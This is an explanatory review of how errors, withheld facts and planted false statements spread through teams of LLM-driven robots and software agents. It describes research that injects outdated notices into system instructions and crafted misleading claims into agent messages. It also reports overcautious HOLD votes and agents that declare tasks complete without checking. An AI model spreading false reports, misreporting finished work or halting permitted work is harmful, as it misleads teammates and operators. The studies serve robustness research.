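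Repeated messages are the simplest coordination failures. A drone kept reminding the arm to put the bowl in the tray when the bowl was already there. Other robots sent the same message several times, or asked about progress on work they had already finished. In each case a robot has lost track of the task and wastes its own time and its teammates' attention. The drone's reminder would start a cascade only if the arm acted on it, for example by looking for a second bowl.

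Requests that a teammate can't carry out come closer to an error cascade. In one published example, a drone asked the fixed arm to open a refrigerator that the arm couldn't reach. The drone was wrong about the arm's reach, and if the arm tried to comply, that mistake would cause a second one. This cascade should end quickly, because the action would fail and the arm would learn why from the feedback. The delay could last longer if the drone meanwhile waited for the door to open. The example doesn't include the arm's response.

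Robots acting on the same object can also fail to coordinate without any false message. In one case, the wheeled robot with an arm put an object within the fixed arm's reach, then picked it up again just as the fixed arm was trying to grasp it. Both robots could have had a correct picture of the room, but they had no rule about which of them should handle the object. Reserving each object for one robot at a time would probably prevent this failure, whereas a message filter would not.

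Some robots also followed the division of work too rigidly. One waited for a teammate to finish exploring when it could have helped to search. The waiting would be a consequence of the leader's mistake if the leader had wrongly assigned all the searching to one robot. If the plan was sensible, the robot was merely inflexible and no error had spread to it from the leader. Researchers need to see the plan as well as the robot's actions to tell which happened.

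Most of the remaining failures are confined to one robot, which might pick up something that isn't on the list or misjudge what is within reach. In a failed run that the researchers publish step by step, the wheeled robot with an arm mistook a fork for one of its targets, noticed the mistake on the next step, and later searched a table again because its memory no longer included its earlier visit. Time ran out before it found the bowl. The robot's errors used up the team's time, but the log doesn't show them causing any teammate to make a mistake.

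The clearest case of an error spreading comes from COHERENT, a centrally coordinated system that the researchers ran for comparison. Three robots had to put a book, a fork and some soap in a tray. By the ninth of 30 steps, the tray held the book and a tube of toothpaste, and the coordinator counted the toothpaste as progress. The soap brought the tray to three objects, and from step 19 to step 26 the coordinator repeatedly told the robots to wait or declared the job complete. At step 27 it asked the fixed arm to pick up the fork, and the arm replied that there was no fork in its surroundings. The other two robots searched until the 30 steps ran out.

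A single error, counting toothpaste as a target, idled the whole team. It spread through commands, because the robots in this version of COHERENT only carry out orders and did not have to make the same error themselves. A comparison with the original list of targets would have caught it at step 9. The valley search went wrong in a similar way when the orchestrator read nine finished rows and sent every drone home.

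This is a single run, which the researchers selected and use to argue for their own design. Their broader results are mixed. When both systems ran on GPT-4o, *DynaHMRC* teams returned to places they had already visited about half as often as COHERENT's, an average of 3.6 times against 7.7. Conflicting actions were almost equally common, averaging 0.57 and 0.63 across the 24 team and task combinations. With all four kinds of robot and a changed goal, the elected-leader teams had about twice as many conflicts, 1.87 against 0.93. Letting robots choose for themselves seems to reduce wasted searching more reliably than it prevents conflicts.

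### Language models above learned control

*RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds components that learn by trial and error to the ordinary control software beneath the language model. Its simulated drones must cover target areas in groups of at least three while an enemy chases them. Each drone's language model proposes a target, and a small trained network gives the drone one of three roles. Nearby drones exchange positions, proposals and roles, and each drone's language model then chooses its final target. A learned navigation policy handles obstacles and formations, and a standard controller flies the drone.

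A drone's role determines how readily it follows others. A Commander chooses largely for itself, a Coordinator gives weight to the Commander's choice, and an Executor mainly follows the Coordinator. If a drone's model produces an unusable answer, a Commander keeps its first proposal, a Coordinator adopts the Commander's target if it is valid, and an Executor follows either the Commander or the Coordinator. This keeps the unusable answer from disrupting the group. However, drones whose own models had failed would still copy a target that was well-formed but mistaken.

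For *RALLY*, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model small enough to run on board a drone, on 8,231 examples produced by GPT-4o. Every drone carries a copy, so they all share any faults the model learned from examples that the filtering missed. Over 30 test episodes, *RALLY* earned a higher average reward than three other methods, and its reward varied less between episodes.

### How reliable one agent is

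An error cascade starts with a single mistake. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single agent fails when commanding ten simulated drones. They call their approach a Web of Drones because each drone appears to the agent as a web service with a fixed list of commands and readings. They gave six models four missions, with ten runs of each, and concluded that general-purpose models still struggle to carry out even simple swarm tasks reliably without extra support.

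GPT-5.2 was the best model at forming a star without collisions, succeeding in six of ten runs. On an irrigation mission, in which drones collected sensor readings and the agent decided whether to water a field, GLM 4.7 succeeded in nine. GLM also completed all ten runs of an area-coverage mission when it had a planning tool. GPT-5.2 completed only two, often because it failed to land the drones and switch off their motors after sending them to the right places. These rates are rough because each is based on ten runs, and six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%.

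Some of the errors would be dangerous in a larger team. The researchers added automatic reminders after seeing agents assume that a task was complete without checking, repeat commands that had no effect, or try to finish while drones were still in the air. The first error is the same one drone 2 made in its report on sector 5, but here the agent had no other agents to mislead.

The irrigation runs also suggest why a second model might help. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine of ten runs but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to water when it shouldn't, and DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to water when it should. Two agents with opposite tendencies would at least disagree, which would give an operator a reason to check the decision.

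The verdict applies to models from around the end of 2025, and newer ones are probably better. In tests by Sautenkov and colleagues, all three newer models completed the planning work in every mission, but they had less to do because fixed software divided the routes and simulated the flights. Based on their results, Iannoli and colleagues recommend putting a layer of tools and checks around the model. This advice is consistent with the rescaled-waypoint episode and is less dated than their percentages.

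### What a mission success rate can't show

None of the three main systems' papers reports an experiment that plants a false statement in one agent's message and tracks how the others respond. Several tests come close to this. *DynaHMRC* replaced half the votes in the leader election with random ones. On the packing task with a fixed goal, success fell from 83% to 78% in teams with two kinds of robot, stayed at about 70% with three, and remained at 100% with four. These results are reassuring about elections, but a leader chosen at random can still write a sensible plan. Tests in which robots dropped out without warning examined the loss of a teammate, not the effect of one that stays and sends false reports.

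Lou and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text to the mission description lowered scores more than rewording it did. This is closer to an error in shared input than to one agent misleading another. They also removed coordination reports, which tested the effect of missing messages.

Success rates don't show how well a team stops errors, because they combine how often agents make mistakes with how often those mistakes ruin the mission. Suppose one agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction *p* of missions, the mistake ruins the mission with probability *s*, and nothing else goes wrong. The mission then fails with probability *p* × *s*. A team whose agents err in 10% of missions and never catch a mistake fails 10% of the time. So does a team whose agents err in 50% of missions and catch four mistakes in five. The first team needs better agents, while the second already stops most errors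 and would gain less from another check.

Planting the mistake separates *p* from *s*, because *p* is then 1 and the failure rate gives *s* directly. In the valley search, researchers could run the same mission with and without a false "searched, clear" report from drone 2 and compare which agents changed their plans. Each mission would need several runs, since a model can answer differently each time. Researchers would have to count how often agents adopted the false report as well as how often missions failed, because a team can adopt it and still succeed by luck.

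Detecting whether robots withhold what they know requires a separate test, which gives each robot a different true fact and checks whether the team combines these facts. The simulators already exist, and AeroWeaver's messages name their sender and recipient, so tracing a planted error there should be fairly easy. Researchers have planted such errors mostly in teams of software agents.

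## Honest robots that fail to pool what they know

A team of robots can make a dangerous decision even when every robot tells the truth. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving each robot different facts and checking whether the team put them together. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Qualcomm, used simulated robots in a home and a hospital. None of the robots flies, but they are more like a drone team than software agents are, because they have cameras and must sometimes choose where to point them.

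### Four decisions that no robot can make alone

In the standard set-up, three robots share a message board for ten rounds. Each robot is an agent running on a vision-language model. In each round, it receives its own camera image, its private facts and the earlier messages, then returns a short rationale, a message, a confidence score and a vote to carry out the task (PROCEED) or stop (HOLD). The robots answer at the same time, so a message can't influence teammates until the next round. The majority of the latest votes decides whether the team proceeds.

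There are four environments:

- In the kitchen, the robots decide whether a sandwich is safe for a man called Bob, who may have an allergy or may be about to eat spoiled food.
- In the living room, they decide whether to carry a table into the next room with everything still on it. A sharp object or a choking hazard matters only if there is a child and no adult is paying attention.
- In the bedroom, they decide whether to deliver a package of medicine. The evidence forms a chain, in which a plan identifies the right package and the label on the package identifies the right care record.
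- In the hospital, they decide whether a patient may enter an MRI scanner room. They must check implants, an oxygen cylinder, an infusion pump and any skin patch, using evidence from six rooms. Only one robot may enter the scanner room, and only one of the others has a badge for the records room.

Each environment has 12 instances, except the hospital, which has 12 at each of two difficulty levels. PROCEED is correct in half of each environment's instances, so a team that always voted HOLD would score 50%.

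### Three true reports and a wrong vote

In one of the kitchen instances, three facts together show that the correct decision is HOLD. Robot 1's private fact is that Bob reacts to cow's-milk cheese. Robot 3 has a key that links a cheese's colour to the kind of milk. Robot 2 has a deep-yellow cheese on its plate, which is cow's-milk cheese according to the key.

The team ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a fast, inexpensive model. In the first round, Robot 1 saw only bread on its plate and reasoned that "no cow's-milk cheese is present to cause Bob any issues". It voted PROCEED and never told the others about the allergy. Robot 3 had a tomato and a sausage, judged both safe and voted PROCEED without mentioning the colour key. Robot 2 told the team, "I have the cheese ready on my plate for the sandwich." It also voted PROCEED, having no reason to think the colour mattered.

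The board now held three votes to proceed. The robots spent the remaining rounds discussing whether they had all the ingredients. The vote stayed unanimous, although each robot had checked only its own plate.

The robots might have succeeded if Robot 1 had posted the allergy. Robot 2 could then have asked whether its yellow cheese was cow's-milk cheese, and Robot 3 could have answered. Robot 1's rationale contained a hint, but it is unclear whether Robot 2 could see it. In the paper's description of the board, teammates read one another's rationales, while under its instructions for analysing the transcripts, only the messages count as visible. Even with the hint, Robot 2 would have needed the colour key.

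This behaviour was common across the five models in the failure analysis. Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined 33 necessary private facts that robots never shared. In 27 cases, the robot holding the fact had compared it only with its own plate or view, and in 32 it had voted PROCEED in the first round. The kitchen instructions probably contributed, because they have the robots assume that food is safe unless a private fact or something visible suggests otherwise. A robot that hears nothing therefore has good reason to vote PROCEED.

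Counting the votes differently would not have helped, because the votes contained no information about the allergy or the cheese. Chu and Shen (2026) give a simpler example in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both connectors are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Because these estimates are always the same, the agents must exchange the names of the connectors to find out whether they match. In a harder version of this task, the best combination of the agents' probabilities was right in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60.

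### Results by model

The paper calls the ten rounds of free discussion Open Deliberation. Five models (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.6 luna and Qwen3.8 27B) averaged 75% accuracy in the kitchen, 61% in the living room and 49% in the bedroom. In the living room, the luna team scored 55%, the Sonnet team 60% and the Flash-Lite team 65%. In the bedroom, the Sonnet team scored 43% and the Flash-Lite team 48%.

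The teams with accuracy near 50% made systematic errors rather than guessing. In the bedroom, they stopped in 94% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in only 7% of the cases where they should have stopped. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy was (6 + 93) / 2, or about 49%. They rarely found the evidence that would have justified a delivery. In the living room, the errors went the other way, and the teams moved the table in 74% of the cases where it was dangerous. The living-room errors are far more worrying, although the two accuracy figures are only 12 points apart.

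GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest models in the study, were nearly perfect in all three household environments. At the hospital's easier level, both reached 92%. At the harder level, the GPT-6 Astra team reached the right decision with all the necessary evidence in 75% of runs, and the Gemini 4 Argon team in 71%. With stronger models, the problem appears mainly on harder tasks, so a team could still fail to pool what it knows on a mission with many locations and conflicting records.

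To find out whether the living-room task was too difficult, the researchers gave every robot all the camera images and private facts from the start. Accuracy rose from 55% to 100% for luna, from 65% to 98% for Flash-Lite and from 60% to 88% for Sonnet. The models and the decision were the same, so the increase is the accuracy the teams had lost because their information was split among the robots. Sonnet was still wrong 12% of the time, and those errors must have other causes, such as poor reasoning or a misread image.

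This control doesn't show whether the teams lost the information because robots didn't report it or because their teammates didn't believe the reports. Giving every robot all the information removes both obstacles, since a robot that sees the scissors itself doesn't have to hear about them from a teammate or believe the report.

### The hidden-profile effect

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows point to the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that individual members hold. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of hidden-profile experiments with people, conducted by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups talked much more about what they all knew than about what only one member knew, and they were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

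Language-model agents have the same difficulty without cameras or robots. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested 15 models on 65 text-only decisions. Teams with the information divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all of it. The researchers selected most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 agents failed them with partial information, so the 30.1% figure does not estimate how teams perform on ordinary work.

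Two of their other results suggest a remedy. On three of the tasks, instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23% to only 47%. On a larger set of 18 tasks, the researchers automatically appended each agent's facts to its first message, and accuracy rose from 4% to 93%. The agents could use the facts once they had them, but were poor at deciding to share them. In a drone team, ordinary software could copy each agent's orders and warnings into the shared picture, so that sharing would not depend on an agent recognising that a teammate needed them.

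### Where the robots lost the information

Teymoorianfard and colleagues traced the necessary facts through the runs that ended in a wrong decision. A team can fail at gathering information because no robot obtains a fact, or because the robot that has it never shares it or shares it only after the decision or camera movement that depended on it. A team can also fail at processing what it has gathered, by ignoring a fact, rejecting it after a teammate disputes it, or drawing the wrong conclusion. The table gives the share of wrong runs with each failure, averaged over the five models. A run can have several failures, so the rows add up to more than 100%.

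| Environment | Never obtained | Never shared | Shared late | Ignored | Disputed and rejected | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | – | 62% | 30% | 7% | 6% | 11% |
| Living room | – | 21% | 15% | 35% | 25% | 23% |
| Bedroom | 88% | 34% | 87% | 38% | 11% | 16% |
| Hospital, easier level | 56% | 89% | 69% | 28% | 9% | 20% |

Two language models labelled the household transcripts. They agreed on at least 93% of the labels for facts that robots never shared, shared late, ignored or rejected. They agreed only slightly more often than chance on the labels for wrong reasoning, so the wrong-reasoning column is the least reliable.

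The bedroom failures are the most relevant to a drone search, because the robots used up their chances to look. Each robot could inspect only one of two places. The robot responsible for packages needed to know the plan's contents before it chose, but in all 60 runs it moved its camera in the first round, before it could have learned them. It inspected the wrong place half the time. In one run, Robot A reported which folder held the patient's plan. In the same round, Robot B listed the folders it could see and moved to the wrong one. Together, their messages identified the right folder, but neither robot could read the other's message until both had moved.

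The living room is the exception to the pattern of missing information, because the robots there often reported the hazard and the team then ignored or rejected it. For luna and Grok, rejection was the most common initial breakdown, accounting for 47% and 71% of wrong runs. If a robot reports scissors and a teammate whose view is blocked convinces the team that there are none, a false belief has spread through messages, which is close to contagion.

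The failure table leaves out decisions that depended on an invented fact or a misread image. These made up 12% of all decisions, right or wrong, in the kitchen, 7% in the living room and 19% in the bedroom. If all of these decisions were wrong, they would account for about half of the errors in the kitchen, a fifth in the living room and over a third in the bedroom. The other errors came from failures to gather, share or use correct information.

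Outside the living room, the teams failed mostly because robots left out information. Contagion models, which follow a false statement from one agent to the next, don't describe this kind of failure. In the allergy case, there was no false report for the others to adopt, and a team that rejected every planted falsehood could still have served the sandwich. MAST, a list of failures recorded in teams of software agents, does include withheld information.

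### Why more discussion doesn't solve it

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tried several simple changes with three of the models. Accuracy levelled off after the first few rounds, even when discussion continued for 20. Teams of five or seven did no better than teams of three, and with Sonnet and Flash-Lite they did worse. Telling the robots to share everything, sending all messages through one hub robot, and weighting votes by confidence did not consistently help.

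Talking can even make a team perform worse. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) compared two simulated household robots working with and without messages. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, messages reduced the share of joint decisions in which both robots chose the same action from 94% to 1.5%, but the success rate also fell, from 71% to 53%. At least 60% of the objects and places the robots mentioned were ones neither had seen, so unsupported statements were a problem as well as missing ones. The three models in the experiment are much older than those in the Massachusetts study, and current models may make fewer unsupported statements.

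Agents that share more facts may still fail to use them. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,620 experiments on software agents, found that agents actively exchanged information but failed to integrate what they received. A useful protocol therefore has to improve both how agents share information and how they integrate it.

### The HUDDLE protocol

HUDDLE, which Teymoorianfard and colleagues designed from their failure analysis, replaces free discussion with fixed stages.

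1. **Grounding.** Each robot asks up to three questions about anything unclear. In the next round, the others answer only if they have evidence.
2. **Sharing.** Each robot posts its relevant private facts. After reading everyone's facts, it posts up to three observations from its camera. Nobody has voted yet.
3. **Assessment.** Each robot lists the conditions for the decision and marks each as satisfied, failed or unknown, using only evidence that someone has reported. It writes an ordered plan for resolving the unknowns and casts its first vote.
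4. **Discussion.** The robots discuss their assessments and revise their votes. A robot that wants to move its camera must announce the move, wait a round for comments, and then confirm or change it.
5. **Challenge.** This stage is optional. Every robot confirms or changes its vote, and any minority still voting HOLD has to confirm once more. If even one of them does, the team stops.

In the allergy case, the sharing stage should put Robot 1's rule and Robot 3's colour key on the board before Robot 2 describes its plate. Robot 2 would then know that the colour of its cheese was worth reporting. The order matters because a robot often can't tell which of its observations are important until it has seen the other robots' facts.

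Asking questions first is most useful when messages must be short. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent with a long table of error codes had to help a teammate who needed a single entry. With a tight limit on message length, teams were right in all 100 cases when the teammate asked first, and in 74 when the agent with the table just sent what would fit. The advantage disappeared when software compressed the table enough to send it whole.

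With the challenge stage included, the largest gain in accuracy for any model was 42 percentage points in the bedroom (Sonnet, from 43% to 85%), 38 in the living room, 18 in the kitchen and 17 in the hospital. Among wrong kitchen runs, the share with an unshared fact fell from 62% to 5%. In the living room, teams moved the table in 9% of the dangerous cases, down from 74%. The hospital result is especially useful because the researchers had not used that environment to design the protocol. HUDDLE raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy there by 8 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 17.

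Exchange-then-Decide, an earlier protocol by Li and colleagues, has each agent share one or two facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. On the 18 text-only tasks, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 80%. In the robot study, it raised accuracy in the living room and bedroom but lowered it in the kitchen, and it scored below HUDDLE in all three. A robot that considers its private fact irrelevant may not include it among the one or two it shares.

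### What HUDDLE costs and leaves unsolved

In the kitchen and living room, HUDDLE used slightly fewer model calls than ten rounds of free discussion. In the bedroom it used more, 54 instead of 33, and Sonnet's input rose from 181,000 to 655,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The extra computing doesn't explain the improvement, because free discussion reached only 67% with the same number of calls and the same rule for announcing camera moves.

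The protocol can also make a cheaper model competitive. In the living room, a luna team with HUDDLE reached 93% for about 2.6 cents per run, while GPT-6 Astra with free discussion reached 100% for about 86 cents. But the model must be able to solve the task once it has the facts. Qwen3-8B, which may be small enough to run on board a robot, scored 48% in the kitchen with free discussion and 45% with HUDDLE. After the researchers trained it on successful runs by stronger models, it reached 92% with HUDDLE.

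HUDDLE also makes some teams too cautious. In the living room, teams stopped in 17% of safe cases, up from 4%. Teams also often vote correctly without all the required evidence. The Sonnet team was right in 85% of bedroom runs but had all the evidence in only 58%.

When the hospital robots shared information better, the team ignored a fact in 55% of wrong runs, up from 28%, because the robots had many more documents to sort through, some outdated or about another patient. The protocol also cannot correct a robot's misreading of an image. With HUDDLE, invented facts and misread images still drove 6% to 12% of decisions in the household environments.

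### From a kitchen to a flight

The results come from 12 situations per environment. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but don't add new situations. Each situation accounts for about 8 percentage points, so a single one could produce GPT-6 Astra's entire gain in the hospital. The larger gains, which appear across several models and environments, are much stronger evidence.

The robots also had time that a drone might not have. The living-room instructions include a five-minute deadline, but no clock ran during the discussion. In the bedroom, HUDDLE took 18 rounds. If each round took two seconds, the median for one model call in the simulated defence game of Ullah and colleagues, the discussion would last 36 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres a second would cover 360 metres in that time. Choosing HOLD and hovering instead would use up flight time. HOLD may still be the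 right default before a strike, where a needless delay usually does less harm than hitting the wrong truck. In a search for a missing hiker, though, stopping leaves sectors unsearched.

The study concerns robots with different owners, which can't simply send all their data to one place. A rescue service or an army owns its whole team, so it could send everything to one orchestrator if the radio links allowed it. The researchers tested a version of this, in which a single model received every robot's images and facts and chose all their actions. With Sonnet in the bedroom, it scored 67%, well above free discussion but below HUDDLE's 85%. Centralising the information removes the need to share it, but the orchestrator still has to ask for things in the right order, and it could move a camera before it knew what to look for.

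All the robots in the study were honest. HUDDLE has them mark a condition as satisfied when a teammate reports evidence for it, and it sends that report to everyone before the first vote. If one robot falsely reported that there was no child in the next room, the same stages that prevent omissions could help the false report spread. The researchers list compromised robots as a problem for future work.

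## One false statement planted in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted a single false statement in teams of software agents and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The agents analysed data, solved mathematics problems and answered science questions. No agents controlled vehicles in this study or in the other experiments that bear on its results, so applying any of the findings to drones is an inference.

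Xie and colleagues used six frameworks, or software packages for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange the agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI put a hub in charge, and in AutoGen and CAMEL all the agents read one shared conversation as peers. Adoption has the same meaning as in the valley search, so an agent that mentioned the statement only to reject it did not count as adopting it.

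### A model of how the statement spreads

The researchers describe the spread with an equation like those used for epidemics. It updates each agent's probability of having adopted the statement, one round of messages at a time:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the false statement in round t.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The grid of all these ones and zeros, called A, describes the team structure.
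- β (beta) is the chance that a message from an agent that holds the statement makes a reader adopt it.
- δ (delta) is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round, because it has forgotten it, say, or checked it.
- Πⱼ means multiplying together the terms for all the other agents.

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the statement and keeps it, and the second is the chance that it didn't hold the statement and adopts it now. The product is the probability that no incoming message convinces the agent, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one does. The average of sᵢ over all agents is the coverage, the expected share of the team that holds the statement.

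Suppose that four drones' agents all hear each other, and that only drone 1's agent holds the false statement that a certain sector is clear. Coverage starts at 25%. For a team of peers, the researchers estimate β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. After one round, drone 1's agent still holds the statement with probability 1 − δ = 0.975, and each of the others has adopted it with probability β = 0.37. Coverage is then (0.975 + 3 × 0.37) / 4, or about 52%.

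In the next round, an agent that has not yet adopted the statement may hear it from three others. Drone 1's message fails with probability 1 − 0.37 × 0.975 = 0.639, and each of the other two fails with probability 1 − 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.863. All three fail with probability 0.639 × 0.863² = 0.476, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.524. After this round, drone 1's agent holds the statement with probability 0.96, and each of the other three agents holds it with probability 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.524 = 0.69. Coverage is then about 76%, and it rises to 89% after one more round. The values of β and δ come from text tasks, so the example illustrates the calculation but doesn't forecast what real drones would do.

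The equation also implies that the statement spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the grid, the size of its largest eigenvalue. While few agents hold the statement, the chances from different messages roughly add up, and the expected number of believers is multiplied each round by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). If every agent hears the same number of others, ρ(A) is that number, so it is 3 for four peers. For a hub with three subordinates, it is √3, or about 1.7.

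For the four drones, βρ(A) is 1.11, far above the δ of 0.025. The growth factor is 2.085, which took coverage from 25% to 52%. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to convince. With β at 0.37, the statement would still spread at first even if every agent dropped it after a single round. To prevent growth with δ at 0.025, β would have to be below 0.025 / 3, or about 0.8%. In this model, making a team of peers somewhat more sceptical delays the spread but doesn't stop it.

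### What the researchers measured to get β and δ

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave a random codeword to one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it exactly over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each team structure. A codeword is neither true nor false, so β here measures repetition, which is much weaker than adoption. The agents also had no reason to correct a codeword, which probably explains why δ was between 0 and 0.025 in every structure. A drone's agent can compare a false search report with its own pictures, so its δ might be far higher.

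The fitted curves follow the observations closely, but each fit adjusts two numbers to match only four averaged points, so a close match is weak evidence for the equation.

The estimates of β also vary a lot between structures, from 0.37 among peers to 0.67 with a hub and 0.92 in a chain. If β only described how readily an agent accepts what it reads, it should be about the same in all three. Perhaps an agent in a chain repeats nearly everything because it has one message to work from, while an agent among peers has four and leaves more out. Whatever the reason, a value of β measured in one structure can't safely be used to predict what happens in another.

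Another problem is that the equation treats every message as a separate attempt. With β at 0.37, an agent adopts the statement 37% of the time after hearing it from one peer, 60% after two and 75% after three, so the first message has the largest effect. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) measured this curve directly by telling an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then recording how likely it was to accept the forecast too. The curve was S-shaped, with the probability of acceptance changing little after a few endorsements and then rising steeply.

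The number of peers needed to persuade an agent depended on who they were. An agent had a 50% chance of adopting a plausible forecast when three expert peers supported it, but it took more than nine unreliable peers to reach the same chance. Agents instructed to be credulous gave in to a single peer, while those instructed to be sceptical never gave in. The experiments used two small models, of three and seven billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger models.

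If drone agents behave like this, one false report might have little effect until other agents repeat it. But a drone reporting on a sector that only it has visited is the closest thing the team has to an expert, so the other agents might accept its report with little support.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated groups of 30 agents. Under the same conditions, the same borderline-plausible claim took over the group in some runs and died out in others. An expected coverage of 52% could therefore mean that about half the missions go almost entirely wrong and the rest are fine.

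### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

The one-way chain reached 92% coverage in the codeword test, although the condition βρ(A) > δ predicts no growth there. No message in such a chain returns to an agent that passed it on, so ρ(A) is zero and βρ(A) cannot exceed δ.

The researchers connected the five agents in a one-way chain, with each agent sending messages only to the next, so a hidden loop can't explain this result. The condition doesn't account for errors that do damage by travelling down the chain once, without continuing to grow. If the first agent holds a false statement and each handover passes it on with probability 0.92, the five agents hold it with probabilities 1, 0.92, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.72. On average, 85% of the team is wrong, although no agent has misled more than one other.

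The condition is correct in the very long run, because the agents would gradually drop the statement and nothing would bring it back. But with the chain's δ of 0.005, the first agent would take about 140 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped it, and a chain planning a drone flight would finish long before then.

Even the 0.92 doesn't cleanly measure one handover, because the researchers fitted the chain by giving all five agents the same starting probability, equal to the coverage seen after the first round, instead of starting the first agent at 1 and the others at 0. This blurs the order in which agents received the codeword, which matters a great deal in a chain. The researchers describe their risk indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor. For a chain, a more useful measure would be the chance that an error survives each handover, which may be low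 if later agents correct what they receive.

### A false instruction and a false message

In the main experiment, the false statement was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues wrote it into the first agent's system instructions, the standing orders an agent receives before any messages. The teams had three or four agents, with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer.

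In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the statement in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, average coverage (the share of agents that adopted it) was 89%. Some of the teams that reached 100% included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, so a checking agent was not enough to stop the spread. In the chain teams, the statement spread one agent at a time. In the hub teams, coverage jumped once the hub had adopted the statement and sent it to its subordinates. In the peer teams, every agent had adopted it within three steps.

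These results come from a mistake placed in system instructions, which is an unusual place for one. Developers train models to follow these instructions, so the first agent was likely to accept the notice and keep using it. The closest equivalent in a vehicle team is a wrong mission order given to the orchestrator. A drone's mistaken report about a sector is different because it arrives as one message among many.

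The same researchers also tested ordinary messages. They inserted one plainly worded false claim and checked whether it ended up in the team's final product, with 60 runs for each of 18 combinations of framework and task. The claim rarely spread. In 17 of the combinations, it contaminated at most 11.7% of final products. In the other, MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, it contaminated 46.7%. Errors may survive more easily where each step builds on the last, but LangChain, which is also a chain, had no contaminated results on the same problems. False claims crafted to mislead spread far more often than plain ones, and contaminated most final products in five of the six frameworks.

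The gap between the two tests can't be attributed entirely to the system instructions, because the tests also used different false statements, and one counted agents while the other counted final products. Still, the plain-message results suggest that not every small error will take over a team.

A drone's mistake probably falls somewhere between a standing order and a stray remark, because its agent treats what it reports as true. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation by having three honest agents discuss a question after one of them had read a false passage that it took for background information. The researchers chose passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading. The misinformed agent's first answer was the intended wrong one in 30% to 64% of discussions.

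Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to switch to its answer than to the answer of any other dissenting peer. It did harm because it disagreed with the others so often. Its place in the speaking order also affected how often the others adopted its answer, which they did in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last.

When one of three agents was misinformed, discussion was no more accurate than a majority vote among agents that had never talked, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. In a vote, the other two agents could outnumber the mistaken one, but discussion gave it a chance to convince them. This supports having drones record their own judgements before they read anyone else's, though doing so doesn't help when only one drone has seen the place in question. Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the information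 might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy under voting.

Agents are much more likely to accept a false claim when another agent keeps repeating it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which one agent promoted an invented claim in every round and published articles that five honest agents could find by searching. When asked about the claims directly, the ten models tested accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds, the honest agents' acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the team structure. GPT-5.5 averaged 50% and Claude Opus 5 averaged 40%. The claims concerned things that don't exist, so the agents had no direct knowledge to check them against. A drone's agent is in a similar position when it receives a claim about a sector it has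 never flown over.

### An error at the hub and an error at a subordinate

Xie and colleagues also varied where they planted the error in the two hub frameworks. Coverage reached 100% in both when the error started in the hub, but only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started in a subordinate. The likely reason is that the hub has to accept a subordinate's error before any other agent can receive it.

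If the figures are shares of agents, those for errors planted in a subordinate are too low for the subordinate to have adopted the error every time. Each team had four agents, so one agent that adopts the error and convinces no others already amounts to 25%. The subordinate must then often have never expressed the error, perhaps because the hub never gave it a task where the error was relevant. The low figures would therefore partly reflect errors that were never expressed, rather than errors the hub stopped.

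A drone's report is harder for a hub to ignore. In the valley search, the orchestrator sent drone 2 to sectors 4 and 5 because it needed information about them and had no other source. A hub will probably accept an error in an answer it requested more often than one in a subordinate's unprompted remark about a data source.

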